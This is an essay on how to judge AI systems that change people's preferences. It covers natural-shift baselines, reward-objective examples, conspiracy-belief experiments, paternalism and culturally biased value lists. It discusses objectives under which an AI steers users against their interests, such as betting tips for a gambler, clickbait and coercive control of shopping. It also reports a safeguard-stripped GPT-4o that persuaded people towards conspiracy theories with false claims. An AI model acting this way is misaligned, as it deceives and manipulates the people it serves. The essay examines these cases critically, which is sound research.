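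## Does change without the AI deserve to be the standard?

Even if an experiment showed researchers exactly what each person would have come to want without the AI, they would still have to explain why coming to want something else should count against the AI.

A defender of the natural-shift baseline can answer in two ways. The first is the verdict reading, on which departing from the baseline is itself wrong. A person's wants should grow out of her own life, and a company that changes how they develop has interfered with something that belongs to her, even if she ends up better off. Someone who holds this view can accept that a large benefit sometimes outweighs the wrong without removing it.

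On the warning reading, a departure from the natural-shift baseline is only evidence that something may have gone wrong. It is a reason to investigate, and if people find nothing bad, the departure needs no justification. The 2022 work on recommenders fits this reading because it used natural shifts to identify which systems needed a closer look.

### Three people on a bad course

Laila's parents took her out of school when she was nine. At thirteen, she says that education isn't for girls like her and that she doesn't miss it, which is an adaptive preference like the fox's. Her brother lends her a phone with an AI tutor, and she uses it to check the accounts for her mother's stall. Six months later, she wants to sit the national exam. Without the tutor, she would still have wanted nothing to do with school. On the verdict reading, the tutor has therefore wronged her, while a chatbot that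 gave her recipes without changing her view of school would have done nothing wrong.

A defender could reply that this is the wrong baseline, and that we should ask what Laila would have wanted if her parents had let her stay at school. That gives a better answer, but we chose that world because we think girls should be able to go to school, not because it lacks AI. The 2022 ideal of natural change, in which a user knows all the available content and controls what she sees, also depends on a view about which conditions are good for forming preferences, though this is a more modest commitment than a list of goods.

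Marek places small bets on football. Without any AI, he would be gambling most nights within a year. A chatbot that answers his questions about odds and leaves his course unchanged matches this baseline, while one that persuades him to ring a helpline departs from it. The same comparison applies to someone drifting towards an extremist movement.

The best defence here is that harming someone is worse than failing to help them, and the idle chatbot only failed to help. Most people accept some distinction of this kind. But it explains only why the idle chatbot might have done nothing wrong, and gives no reason to think that the helpful one did anything wrong.

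If designers also use the baseline to score the AI's actions, the AI may do worse than stand by. The natural-shifts objective scores each action by the preferences Marek would have had without the AI. Suppose that by month twelve there would have been an 80% chance that he craved betting tips and scored them at +10, and a 20% chance that he had given up gambling and scored them at −10. A neutral reply scores 0 in either case. The average score for tips is

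$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 6,$$

so the AI gives him tips. It does so even if Marek has in fact given up, because his actual state doesn't enter the calculation.

Viktor has panic attacks and has come to prefer staying indoors. He asks a therapy chatbot to help him change, and after some months he wants to go out again. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason for building an AI for therapy or education. But Viktor's request doesn't affect whether the chatbot counts as influencing him, because the formal definition of influence compares only how likely his states of mind are with and without the chatbot.

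The verdict on Viktor's chatbot also depends on whether the local clinic could have treated him. If a human therapist there would have been just as successful, he would have recovered anyway, and his recovery with the chatbot matches his baseline. If the clinic has a two-year waiting list, the same conversations and the same recovery are a large departure from that baseline. On the verdict reading, the chatbot wrongs Viktor only when he has nobody else to help him, which is when he needs it most.

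The warning reading works better for Laila and Viktor, because someone can look into their cases and clear the AI. It doesn't help Marek, because a chatbot that leaves him on his course produces no departure and so no warning. Someone would have to notice his trouble in another way.

### Derek and the life he would have wanted

An AI can respect a baseline by serving the wants a person would have had without it, or by keeping the person on the course he would have taken. The case of Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, shows that these two approaches can conflict.

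Without the AI, Derek never gets round to writing. He therefore never discovers that he hates the life, and his ambition survives. In the model, the probability that he is still ambitious at step $t$ under inaction is 1 at every step, so the natural-shifts objective reduces to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\text{ambitious}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

This is the same as scoring by his initial preferences, so the AI again pushes him into a poet's life and keeps him there, even though he later scores that life at −10 a step. Those later scores don't count because the objective uses the scores of the Derek who stayed at home, and who kept dreaming about poetry only because he never had to test his ambition.

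The same thing happens in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example. The default there is ordinary news. A reader who gets only ordinary news keeps trusting the service, and a trusting reader rates clickbait highly. The natural-shifts objective uses that reader's preferences, so it selects clickbait every time, even after clickbait has disillusioned the actual reader.

Someone could defend the AI in Derek's case. He wanted to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy, and people do knowingly choose hard vocations. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as undesirable, though they accept that readers may disagree with such judgements. What the AI does later is harder to defend, since nothing Derek learns about himself can make it stop.

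Designers can avoid all this with the constrained objective, which forbids any departure from the baseline. The AI then leaves Derek alone, but it also does nothing for almost everyone else in Carroll and colleagues' examples, because the AI has only one or two actions besides doing nothing, and these change the person. If the AI trainer nudges Diana off the couch, for example, she is energised at the next step. That would never have happened if the AI had done nothing, so the probabilities no longer match the baseline and the constraint rules out the nudge.

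A real assistant has many more options, and some of them would leave people's preferences as they were. But the constraint would still exclude what the tutor did for Laila and what the chatbot did for Viktor. A defender could relax it to forbid only large departures, which would make sense if those were usually worse than small ones.

### Advertisers, friends and propagandists

The cases so far involve unusually bad luck, but the parity objection is more general. Other people shape everyone's wants, with or without AI, and often for their own purposes. Carroll and colleagues mention marketing, political campaigns and government "nudge" units as well as therapy and teaching. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research on how desires spread by imitation and how social networks determine which ideas and behaviours people encounter. Even wording matters, since more people favour a medical treatment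 when a doctor describes its results in terms of survival rather than deaths, although the probabilities are identical.

So advertisers and propagandists partly shape the baseline. A seventeen-year-old might, for example, take up sports betting because of the adverts in her feed. If a recommender shows her fewer of them and she never becomes interested, her preferences differ from what they would have been without it. On the verdict reading, the recommender has wronged her by reducing the advertisers' influence on her.

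People also don't generally object to deliberate attempts to shape preferences. Schools try to make children care about fairness and self-control, and health services try to weaken patients' desire for drugs. *Constructive Alignment* notes that many institutions treat this as part of their job. If a teacher may do this, a defender of the verdict reading needs to explain why an AI tutor may not.

The usual reply is that AI influence differs in scale, in how well it is aimed and in who controls it.

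Scale matters because the mistakes of separate people partly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 teachers each shift their pupils' interest in history by five points, some up and some down at random. The average across all pupils would typically move by about $5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$ points. A single AI tutor that lowers every pupil's interest by five points moves the average by five points. Real influences aren't this independent, since fashions and advertising campaigns also push many people the same way. But one widely used model could remove much of the variety that remains.

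AI can also target its influence more precisely. An advertiser might test a handful of slogans, while a company can train a model on the responses of millions of users, and the model can then adapt its argument to each person. With a poor training target, such as time spent on the app, the model may get very good at changing people's preferences in ways that nobody would have chosen for them.

Finally, a single operator can change the direction of an AI's influence on all its users at once, whereas nobody has that sort of control over a country's teachers, friends and relatives. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which Americans talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers instructed the model to argue for the theory, belief rose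 by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, they also instructed it to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. When the model argued against the theories, the accuracy instruction made little difference: belief fell by 12.9 points without it and by 11.0 with it. A few sentences in a prompt removed most of the misleading effect, and an operator could delete them just as easily.

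These differences give regulators good reason to watch a large AI company more closely than a persuasive relative. They also support the warning reading, because an undetected mistake would affect so many people. But they don't show that unassisted change has any authority. A state broadcaster also reaches millions of people under one controller, while an AI tutor that a single school builds for its own pupils does not, so the reply is an objection to concentrated and well-aimed influence from any source.

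### Conversations that reduced false beliefs

If AI influence were nearly always harmful, it would be reasonable in practice to limit preference change to what would happen without the AI, whether or not that baseline is justified in theory. The best-known evidence against that premise comes from experiments on conspiracy theories.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the researchers, quoted by Nieman Lab, found the effect "undiminished" after at least two months. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and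 none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

Later experiments tested why this works, including whether people simply defer to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect persists even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed on health topics despite people seeing them as AI.

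In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. When they warned people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points. That was not detectably different from the standard conversation, although the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if the warning removed more than about half the effect. The influence apparently didn't need to be covert, and it depended mainly on evidence.

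The second experiment included a control group, which talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in this group and by 14.6 points among people who had the standard conversation. Of those who started out thinking their theory more likely true than false, 23.1% ended up thinking it more likely false after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The researchers measured belief immediately after the conversation, so this experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts.

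Newer evidence on persistence is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both, a debunking conversation with a language model lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new attempt. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower after a month.

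On the verdict reading, where any departure from the natural shift counts as wrong, a chatbot that talks someone out of a false theory has wronged her, unless the standard covers only preferences. On the warning reading, where a departure is only a reason to investigate, a reviewer could check the chatbot's claims, find them accurate and clear the chatbot.

The reviewer wouldn't learn much from the size of the change. In another experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues removed nearly all the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o and again randomly assigned it to argue for or against the theory.

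| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief, 0–100 scale | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Participants who moved at least 40 points the AI's way | 7% | 16% |
| Participants' rating of its arguments, 1–5 | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Claims that an automated fact-check rated false | 26.5% | 11.8% |

The two average changes were about the same size. Participants preferred the arguments of the AI that was promoting conspiracy theories and found it more collaborative, so their approval would have favoured the wrong AI. The fact-check was a better guide, because it rated 91% of the theories as false and found more than twice as many false claims when the model argued for them. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, and people then believed the theory less than they had at the start.

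#### From beliefs to preferences

These experiments all measured beliefs, and their findings apply only partly to preferences. A change of belief can alter what someone wants as a means to an end. A man who stops believing that vaccines contain microchips may decide to get vaccinated, because he wanted to stay healthy all along. The 2024 experiment found changes in what people intended to do about their theories. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no effect on support for political violence, perhaps because it was already very low.

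We can learn less from the experiments about wants that don't rest on a factual mistake. Marek may know the odds and still want to bet. The conversations worked mainly by supplying evidence, so we can't assume they would change what he wants, or that whatever did would respect his judgement as much.

Preferences also can't be fact-checked. A reviewer can clear a chatbot that corrected someone's beliefs by showing the new beliefs are more accurate. To clear the tutor that made Laila want an education, the reviewer has to say why wanting it is better for her. An objective-good standard provides a reason, but that reason is open to dispute in a way that the composition of contrails is not.

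### What would settle it

More data can't settle whether a departure from the baseline is wrong in itself. Those who think it is need an argument that covers cases in which the person is well informed, asked for the change and is better off for it. They could test their view by comparing two cases. Suppose Laila's aunt, instead of the AI, had taught her the same lessons with the same patience, and Laila had come to want the same exam. If they think the aunt did nothing wrong, they must explain how the tutor's case differs. If they answer that a distant company controls the tutor, or that the tutor teaches a million other girls to want the same thing, they are objecting to concentrated power. If they answer only that the tutor is an AI, they have kept the verdict reading but still need a reason for it.

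The warning reading depends on a question that researchers could answer: are departures from the baseline more often harmful than changes that stay close to it? The conspiracy experiment shows that we can't take this for granted. Suppose that equal numbers of people talked to each version of the AI, and a reviewer knows only that one of them moved by at least 40 points. The probability that the AI had been promoting the theory is

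$$\frac{7}{7 + 16} \approx 30\%,$$

which is lower than the 50% the reviewer would have started from. In that experiment, a very large change was a sign that the AI had been debunking. The figure would be different for a real product, where nobody assigns half the users to a chatbot that corrects them.

To find out, researchers could sample users of a tutor, a companion app and a news feed, including people whose preferences stayed close to the baseline. Assessors would then judge whether each person was better or worse off, without knowing how far that person had departed from the baseline. They would need a separate standard for "worse off", because using the baseline would assume the answer. If large departures were harmful more often than small ones, companies could use them as a warning sign. If not, companies would do better to look for other signs, such as false claims or users who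 can't stop. Including people who stayed close to the baseline would also show how many cases like Marek's the warning sign misses.

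## May people's wants be judged by goods they reject?

Anyone who assesses whether an AI has left people better or worse off will sometimes disagree with them. Nora, who came to prefer a companion chatbot to her friends, says she is content. An assessor whose list of goods includes friendship may conclude that the chatbot has harmed her. If the chatbot then tried to change her mind, many people would call that paternalism.

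The objection has five steps:

1. By an objective-good standard, Nora can be worse off even though she sincerely and competently judges that she is better off.
2. An AI that acts on this verdict steers her away from what she wants or overrides her choice.
3. She hasn't agreed to this.
4. Steering or overriding a competent adult for her own good, without her agreement, fails to respect her.
5. So an AI that applies the standard to Nora fails to respect her.

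A designer could avoid step 3 by asking for Nora's agreement, which makes her endorsement part of the test. One could also reject step 4, since most people accept a little paternalism, such as seat-belt laws. But voters can remove the politicians who pass those laws, whereas Nora's chatbot belongs to a company. Most defenders of objective goods instead deny that their verdict goes against her, or that anyone has to act on it to her detriment.

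### Judging without acting

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because people can judge that something is bad for someone without acting on that judgment. Nora's sister may think the chatbot is bad for Nora and never mention it. Researchers can report that an app's heavy users have fewer people to turn to without doing anything to those users.

This is a good defence of research and audits, but it doesn't cover training. A reward function exists to change what an AI does. If designers include friendship in it, the AI will try to get Nora to see her friends.

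Judging people's wants by goods they reject may be insulting even if nobody acts on the judgment. Capability theorists hold that people are entitled to certain capabilities even if they are satisfied without them. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses the worry that discounting people's strongly held preferences in this way calls their rationality into question.

That depends on how the assessor explains the preference. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts two kinds of theory. The first holds that a woman who accepts abuse is irrational, lacks autonomy or isn't acting in keeping with her identity. The second holds that accepting it can be a sound response to the alternatives she has. An assessor who takes the second view can criticise a person's options without criticising her reasoning. For example, the assessor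 can say that Laila, whose parents took her out of school at nine, has missed something important, and also that she was sensible not to pine for it.

It is harder to be as tactful about Nora. If her friends would welcome her back, bad options don't explain her preference. The assessor has to say either that she is wrong about what friendship is worth or that the chatbot has distorted her judgement. The second claim would need evidence.

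### Protecting her options

Nussbaum's main answer to the charge of paternalism is that governments should secure capabilities and let adults decide whether to use them. If Nora could return to her friends but chooses not to, she still has the capability, so an assessor who counts only capabilities has no objection. Step 1 is then false in her case. But an assessor who counts friendship itself as a good still thinks she has lost something, so not every defender of objective goods can give this answer.

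Some economists would defer to her even more. Robert Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, argues that opportunity comes before welfare and before particular goods such as health. He writes about markets rather than AI, but one of his examples fits changing preferences well. Someone choosing a pension at thirty may not know whether she will later want to take a world cruise or leave money to rehome stray dogs, but she can still prefer a larger pension because it will give her more to spend on whatever she comes to want.

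*Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) examines Sugden's complaint that society or theorists could use Sen's approach to decide what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly. It finds that the complaint succeeds on a narrow reading of Sen but has less force on a broad one. It also defends Nussbaum, who, like John Stuart Mill, lets people act on whatever desires they have as long as they don't harm others.

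If Nora could leave, protecting capabilities would permit the company to tell her how many hours she spends with the chatbot and to make it easy to stop, but not to secretly make the chatbot duller on Friday nights so that she goes out.

The difficulty is that people lose some capabilities by not using them. Suppose Nora's ease with other people starts at 100 and falls by 4% of its current value each month she avoids company, and that she needs at least 50 to sustain a friendship. Her ease would be about 61 after a year and would drop below 50 in the seventeenth month. Nora can protect this capability only by spending time with people, but the approach was supposed to leave that functioning to her.

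Nussbaum makes an exception for children, because a child who doesn't study won't have the capabilities she needs as an adult. That exception covers Laila, who is thirteen. The company could warn Nora that she is getting out of practice and offer to help. If she declines, a defender of capabilities has to accept the loss or push her to practice.

Accepting Nora's decision to let the capability go seems more consistent, since she had a real opportunity to keep it and declining was one way to use that opportunity. But the chatbot may be the reason she declined. If it soothes every doubt she raises, the objection no longer clearly applies, because step 1 assumes that she judges competently. The assessor would need evidence of impaired judgment other than her refusal, such as her inability to name anything she has given up, because otherwise the assessor could dismiss anyone who disagreed.

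Sugden's approach gives even less protection here. He treats autonomy as a person's own sense of being in control. An AI could change what Nora wants without reducing her options or making her feel pushed, and by his measure she would have lost neither opportunity nor autonomy. He could reply that nobody else is entitled to say she has lost anything. That is consistent, but it doesn't address the problem that the AI can shape the judgment Nora uses to decide whether she has lost anything.

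### Rules that bind the company

An objective-good standard could also apply to developers and regulators and leave users alone. Ratti and Graves, who write for people who build AI, distinguish rules that public institutions enforce from ethical choices that developers make beyond what the law requires. Either a rule or a developer's choice could stop a chatbot from pleading with Nora when she tries to log off, or stop a company from training it to maximise the time she spends with it. These restrictions wouldn't take away anything she is likely to want.

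Other rules on companies do restrict their customers. Sugden discusses regulations that require carmakers to meet an average standard of fuel efficiency. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends them, arguing that buyers give too little attention to fuel costs even when labels show them. The regulations apply only to manufacturers, but they change which cars people can buy. A rule that made every companion chatbot less affectionate would also apply only to developers, but Nora would feel its effects every evening.

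Sugden asks whether car buyers themselves believe that they neglect fuel costs. If they don't, he thinks an argument for the regulations addressed to them can't begin. By contrast, most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they have reason to welcome a regulator who makes companies display the important clauses prominently. Similarly, a company could tell Nora that friends tend to stop calling people who don't reply, and ask whether she had noticed. The reminder helps her by her own standards if she hadn't noticed and is sorry, but if she knew and doesn't mind, the company has no error to correct.

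Sugden concedes that two kinds of case need more attention than his book gave them, and illustrates both with a hypermarket opening in a small town. In the first, a resident fears how the store will change his preferences but can't resist its range and prices, so he might want limits on his own future options. In the second, residents who never chose to be affected pick up new tastes from the store's customers.

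Limiting the use of companion chatbots isn't always paternalistic. In her first week, Nora might ask the app to cap her use at half an hour a day, and the company isn't being paternalistic if it enforces the cap she requested. If all her friends turn to chatbots, she may also have nobody to call, even if she never uses one herself. A regulator who limits the product for that reason is protecting people from the effects of other people's choices, which isn't paternalistic either.

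### Philosophers who defend adapted preferences

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who fails to become a concert pianist may come to prefer teaching, and it would be odd to tell her that this preference doesn't count. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal to separate worthy adaptive preferences from unworthy ones, so if Nora thinks over her preference for the chatbot and stands by it, that counts in its favour. He accepts that some reflection is inadequate, but thinks that requiring full information about every alternative would demand too much.

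Another philosopher, Dale Dorsey, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. A painter who goes blind might come to love music more than painting. His preference would have adapted to his options, but the change seems good for him. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh would have been just as badly off if their lack of anger had come from a calm temperament.

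Defenders of an objective-good standard can accept this, since they judge the women's situation by nutrition rather than by how their preferences arose. But in Nora's case, they then have to defend the value of the friendships she gave up, and can't just say that she prefers the chatbot only because it changed her.

The origin of a preference still matters as evidence. If the chatbot would have made Nora content whether or not it was good for her, her contentment is little evidence either way. An assessor can therefore set aside her testimony as a reason to approve of the change, but doing so doesn't show that the chatbot was bad for her.

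Harriet Baber, who defends judging welfare by preferences, doubts that many of the people in these examples have adapted at all. People who put up with bad conditions may be choosing the best available option, and would take something better if they could. On this reading, the women in Andhra Pradesh may always have preferred clean water, and learned from the government programme that they could demand it. We could look for such preferences by asking people about options they don't have. Nora might prefer the chatbot to a long bus ride to see people she hardly knows, but not to a good friend next door who is free every evening. If so, she still wants friendship, and a company could help her find it without judging her by a good she rejects.

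Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women in poverty, keeps the category of adaptive preference but makes it harder to apply. She counts a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if those conditions improved and the person had a chance to question it. She wants public institutions to start from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and refine it in discussion with the people concerned. The verdict is then a suspicion that someone like Laila can correct, and anyone who wants to help her has to find out first what she cares about.

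Khader's answer works less well for an app with millions of users, because someone has to hold all those discussions. A company would be tempted to give the job to the chatbot, which may be persuasive and profitable. Also, a well-fed adult with housing, work and friends who would take her back may not be below the level of basic flourishing. In that case, Khader's account gives no grounds for intervening, even if friendship is good for Nora.

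### Paternalism in the natural-shift baseline

An AI that keeps people close to their natural-shift baselines can still refuse what they ask for, so the objection seems to apply even though an assessor who uses such a baseline needn't say that anyone is worse off. Viktor, for example, wants a therapy chatbot to help him stop preferring to stay indoors. The constrained objective forbids any departure from how he would have changed without the AI, so the chatbot can't help him if he wouldn't have recovered anyway. The designers will presumably say that the rule protects him from the chatbot's influence. So they have overridden his choice for his own good without his agreement, although nobody has claimed that going outside is bad for him.

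A defender could answer that declining to help isn't overriding anyone, since Viktor can look for help elsewhere. That is fair if other help is available. The answer is weaker if the local clinic has a two-year waiting list, and weaker still if every AI company follows the same rule.

The problem also arises when the person has made conflicting requests. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would break a commitment she deliberately asked it to keep. A designer who used the natural-shifts objective would forecast how much Alice would have wanted fast food by now without the assistant, and would decide on that basis, so neither of her requests would count in itself.

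Defenders of the natural-shift baseline could exempt changes that people ask for. Viktor would then get his help, but the designers would have to decide which requests the AI had caused. Nora's request for a chatbot that never mentions her friends might be one of those.

Sugden's wider criticism of paternalist economics also bears on the baseline. He argues that economists who try to correct people's choices often assume that each person contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, hidden behind errors of attention and self-control. Some errors are easy to identify, as when a woman chooses a box of pears over a box of apples because she misremembers the pears as bananas. If she would have chosen the apples had she looked, there is no need to object to correcting her. But in one experiment, researchers described the same investment to people either by its final payout or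 by its rate of return. When people who didn't understand compound interest valued the two versions differently, the researchers treated the answer about the payout as correct. Sugden replies that both descriptions are legitimate, and that people may have no consistent underlying valuation.

The 2022 work on recommenders took an all-knowing user as its ideal, but there may be no single fact about what such a user would want. The formal definition of influence avoids this problem because it depends only on how an ordinary person would have changed if the AI had done nothing. An objective-good standard avoids it too, since an assessor can hold that friendship is good for Nora without claiming that she secretly wants it.

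### How rewarding a good can turn someone against it

Suppose designers decide that paternalism is sometimes justified and train an AI on a privileged reward, the single reward function they consider correct. Carroll and colleagues warn that the AI may then push people away from the preferences that this reward encodes. The reward stays the same whatever a person comes to want, so the AI's score doesn't depend directly on whether she shares the designers' values or hates them. If she rejects those values in the highest-scoring outcomes, the AI will lead her to reject them. In their example, Derek becomes a poet and then can't stand being one.

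The same could happen with an objective good. Suppose Alice's assistant earns one point for every healthy dinner she eats. If it encourages her, she eats five a week and continues to care about her health. If it takes over her shopping and refuses to order anything but healthy food, she eats seven a week and comes to resent healthy eating. After a year, the company withdraws the assistant.

| | Encouragement | Control |
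|---|---|---|
| Healthy dinners per week with the assistant | 5 | 7 |
| Points after one year | 260 | 364 |
| Healthy dinners per week once it has gone | 5 | 2 |
| Healthy dinners over two years | 520 | 468 |

An assistant whose objective covers only the first year will choose control. If the objective also covers the second year, when the assistant is gone, it will choose encouragement. But if the assistant will always be there to do the shopping, control scores higher however many years the objective covers, so Alice's turn against healthy food never gives the assistant a reason to choose differently.

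The designers could add points for Alice's own concern for her health. That would discourage the assistant from alienating her, but it would also encourage another kind of paternalism by rewarding the assistant for changing her values directly, by whatever method worked. To avoid both kinds, the designers would have to limit the assistant's methods as well as score the results, for instance by forbidding it to deceive her or block her orders.

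### Who acts, who can object and how often the judgement is wrong

Whether an objective-good standard is paternalistic in practice depends partly on who uses it. Ruan argues that before people can value an AI system by its effect on flourishing, they must specify a legitimate decision procedure, among other things. A regulator answers to the public but usually sees only averages. A company knows far more about Nora, but it earns money from her habits. An AI that acts on its own assessment during a private conversation is the hardest to justify, because she may never find out that it made one.

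Nora can contest the verdict only if someone tells her what it is and what evidence supports it. She might correct a factual mistake, such as a claim that she has stopped seeing anyone, when she plays in a band that the app has no record of. She might also accept the facts but deny that friendship matters as much as the assessor thinks. An appeals process that considered only the facts would not answer the paternalism objection, which is about this disagreement over values. For a reminder, the appeal can simply be a setting that lets her turn it off.

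Finally, we need to find out how often these judgements are wrong. Outsiders have a poor record on at least disability, where people without disabilities tend to rate life with a disability lower than disabled people rate their own lives. Defenders of objective goods may answer that some of this contentment is itself adaptive, but they need evidence for that.

Even a fairly accurate test would misjudge many people if the harm were uncommon. Suppose 10% of an app's users have lost an important capability because of it, and a test detects 80% of them but flags 15% of everyone else. Of 1,000 users, the test would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 135, so only 37% of the flagged users would have lost the capability.

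Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to them next. If acting on a correct judgement does a benefit $B$ and acting on a mistaken one does a harm $C$, acting is worthwhile on balance when the probability $p$ that the judgement is correct satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

A reminder that Nora can dismiss might do 10 units of good if she needs it and 1 unit of harm if she doesn't, so it would be worth sending if the probability that she needs it is above about 9%. Taking the chatbot away might do 30 units of good or 30 of harm, so it would require a probability above 50%. At 37%, the company could justify the reminder but not the removal.

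Researchers could estimate the real figures by following flagged and unflagged users. They could ask users' friends whether they would still welcome contact, and invite users to try a month without the chatbot before choosing freely whether to return. The friends' answers would test the claim that Nora had lost her options. Her choice after the month would be harder to interpret, because a month without the chatbot would also change her. Someone who thinks that even a correct judgement gives nobody the right to steer her would object however low the error rate was, but could still accept a reminder she had asked for or a ban on chatbots that plead with users to stay.

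## Whose list of goods would the AI use?

Suppose Nora asks the chatbot company to warn her whenever the chatbot causes her to lose something important, and lets the company decide what counts as important. The warnings aren't paternalistic, because she asked for them. But someone at the company still has to write the list of goods, and the parochialism objection is that they may write down what people of one culture, class or profession happen to value. The objection applies even to researchers who never act on their verdicts, since people who don't share the values behind a verdict may have no reason to accept it.

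### Two verdicts on one change

Jun is twenty-seven, the eldest of three children, and lives with his parents in Taichung, Taiwan. When he starts asking a chatbot about money and arguments at home, he wants to keep living with them. A year later, he wants his own flat across the city. The chatbot has told him nothing false and has never urged him to leave, but it has kept asking what he wants.

Clara, a humanist, counts this as a gain because Jun now has his own idea of how to live. Laukkonen and colleagues describe modern humanistic and existentialist traditions as emphasising self-authorship. Bowen, a Confucian, counts it as a loss because Jun is losing interest in duties that were making him a better person. Confucianism emphasises harmony, obligations within a hierarchy and moral self-cultivation. Clara and Bowen agree about what happened. To support her view, Clara could cite practical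 reason from Nussbaum's list, and Bowen could cite affiliation from the same list.

Neither tradition represents the views of a whole country. Jun's mother might agree with Clara, and many American grandparents would agree with Bowen. The objection doesn't depend on relativism, because one of the two views may be right. But a developer who adopts Clara's view because everyone in the office shares it hasn't shown that it is right, and the AI will count every case like Jun's as a success.

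### The values that language models express

Some evidence suggests that current models lean Clara's way. Jeripity Venkata (*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one dilemma, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents need support. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

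Advice in English to a user who named no country averaged 4.23. When users named their country and wrote in its language, the average fell to 3.74, and to 2.93 for Hindi. The models adapted, but most of their advice stayed on the individualist side. When users had already named their country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by about 0.14 points, but made Gemini's more individualist by about the same amount.

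No human checked the scores, and the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). The judges were also given each user's country, which may have affected what they counted as individualist. Jeripity Venkata also compares the advice with local opinion in the World Values Survey, but those comparisons are hard to trust because the paper gives India's benchmark on women's careers as 2.08 in one place and 1.00 in another.

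Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. Ten models answered enough questions for the researchers to place them on a map of national cultures that Tao and colleagues used in 2024 to study GPT models. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values. All ten models, including the four from Chinese developers, were in the self-expression half.

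The researchers also tested how far anyone can trust a model's position on the map. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio,

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

The first term in the numerator is how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same prompt, and the second is how much they vary when researchers reword it. The denominator is how much the models' average answers differ. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, which means the variation from repeating and rewording prompts was larger than the difference between models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

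This undermines any claim that one model is more Swedish than another. The finding of a shared tilt is less affected, because the ratio would also be high if every model gave nearly the same answer. On average, friendlier and more combative prompts moved the models further towards self-expression, so the neutral wording didn't create the tilt. Still, a model's answer to a question about abortion is weak evidence of how it would judge Jun's wish to move out.

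### Making a list less parochial

Defenders of objective goods have several replies. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) describes her ten capabilities as general goals that each society can specify further. For example, Taiwan and Sweden could both aim to secure affiliation, one of the ten, and have quite different housing policies. Nussbaum also calls for a list that is "tentative and revisable".

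She also hopes that people will reach agreement from different starting points, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic may want girls to learn to read because God gave them minds, while a secular liberal may want it because reading lets them run their own lives. Both can support the same schools without agreeing about God.

Nussbaum answers the charge that her approach is Western by saying that people in every culture ask what they are able to do. That shows the question is widespread, but people can answer it differently. Her comparison of constitutions is more persuasive. The US Constitution mostly limits what the state may do, whereas the Indian constitution expresses many rights in positive terms and has allowed affirmative action for women and lower castes. India reserves a third of village council seats for women, and Nussbaum says her approach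 strongly suggests such measures. On this point her list is closer to Indian law than to a common American reading of rights.

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warns that a "fixed and final" list couldn't change as people's understanding improves, so he leaves the choice of list to public discussion. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he adds that this discussion can't be impartial if it is confined to one nation. People in Taichung and California should therefore both hear how outsiders see their customs.

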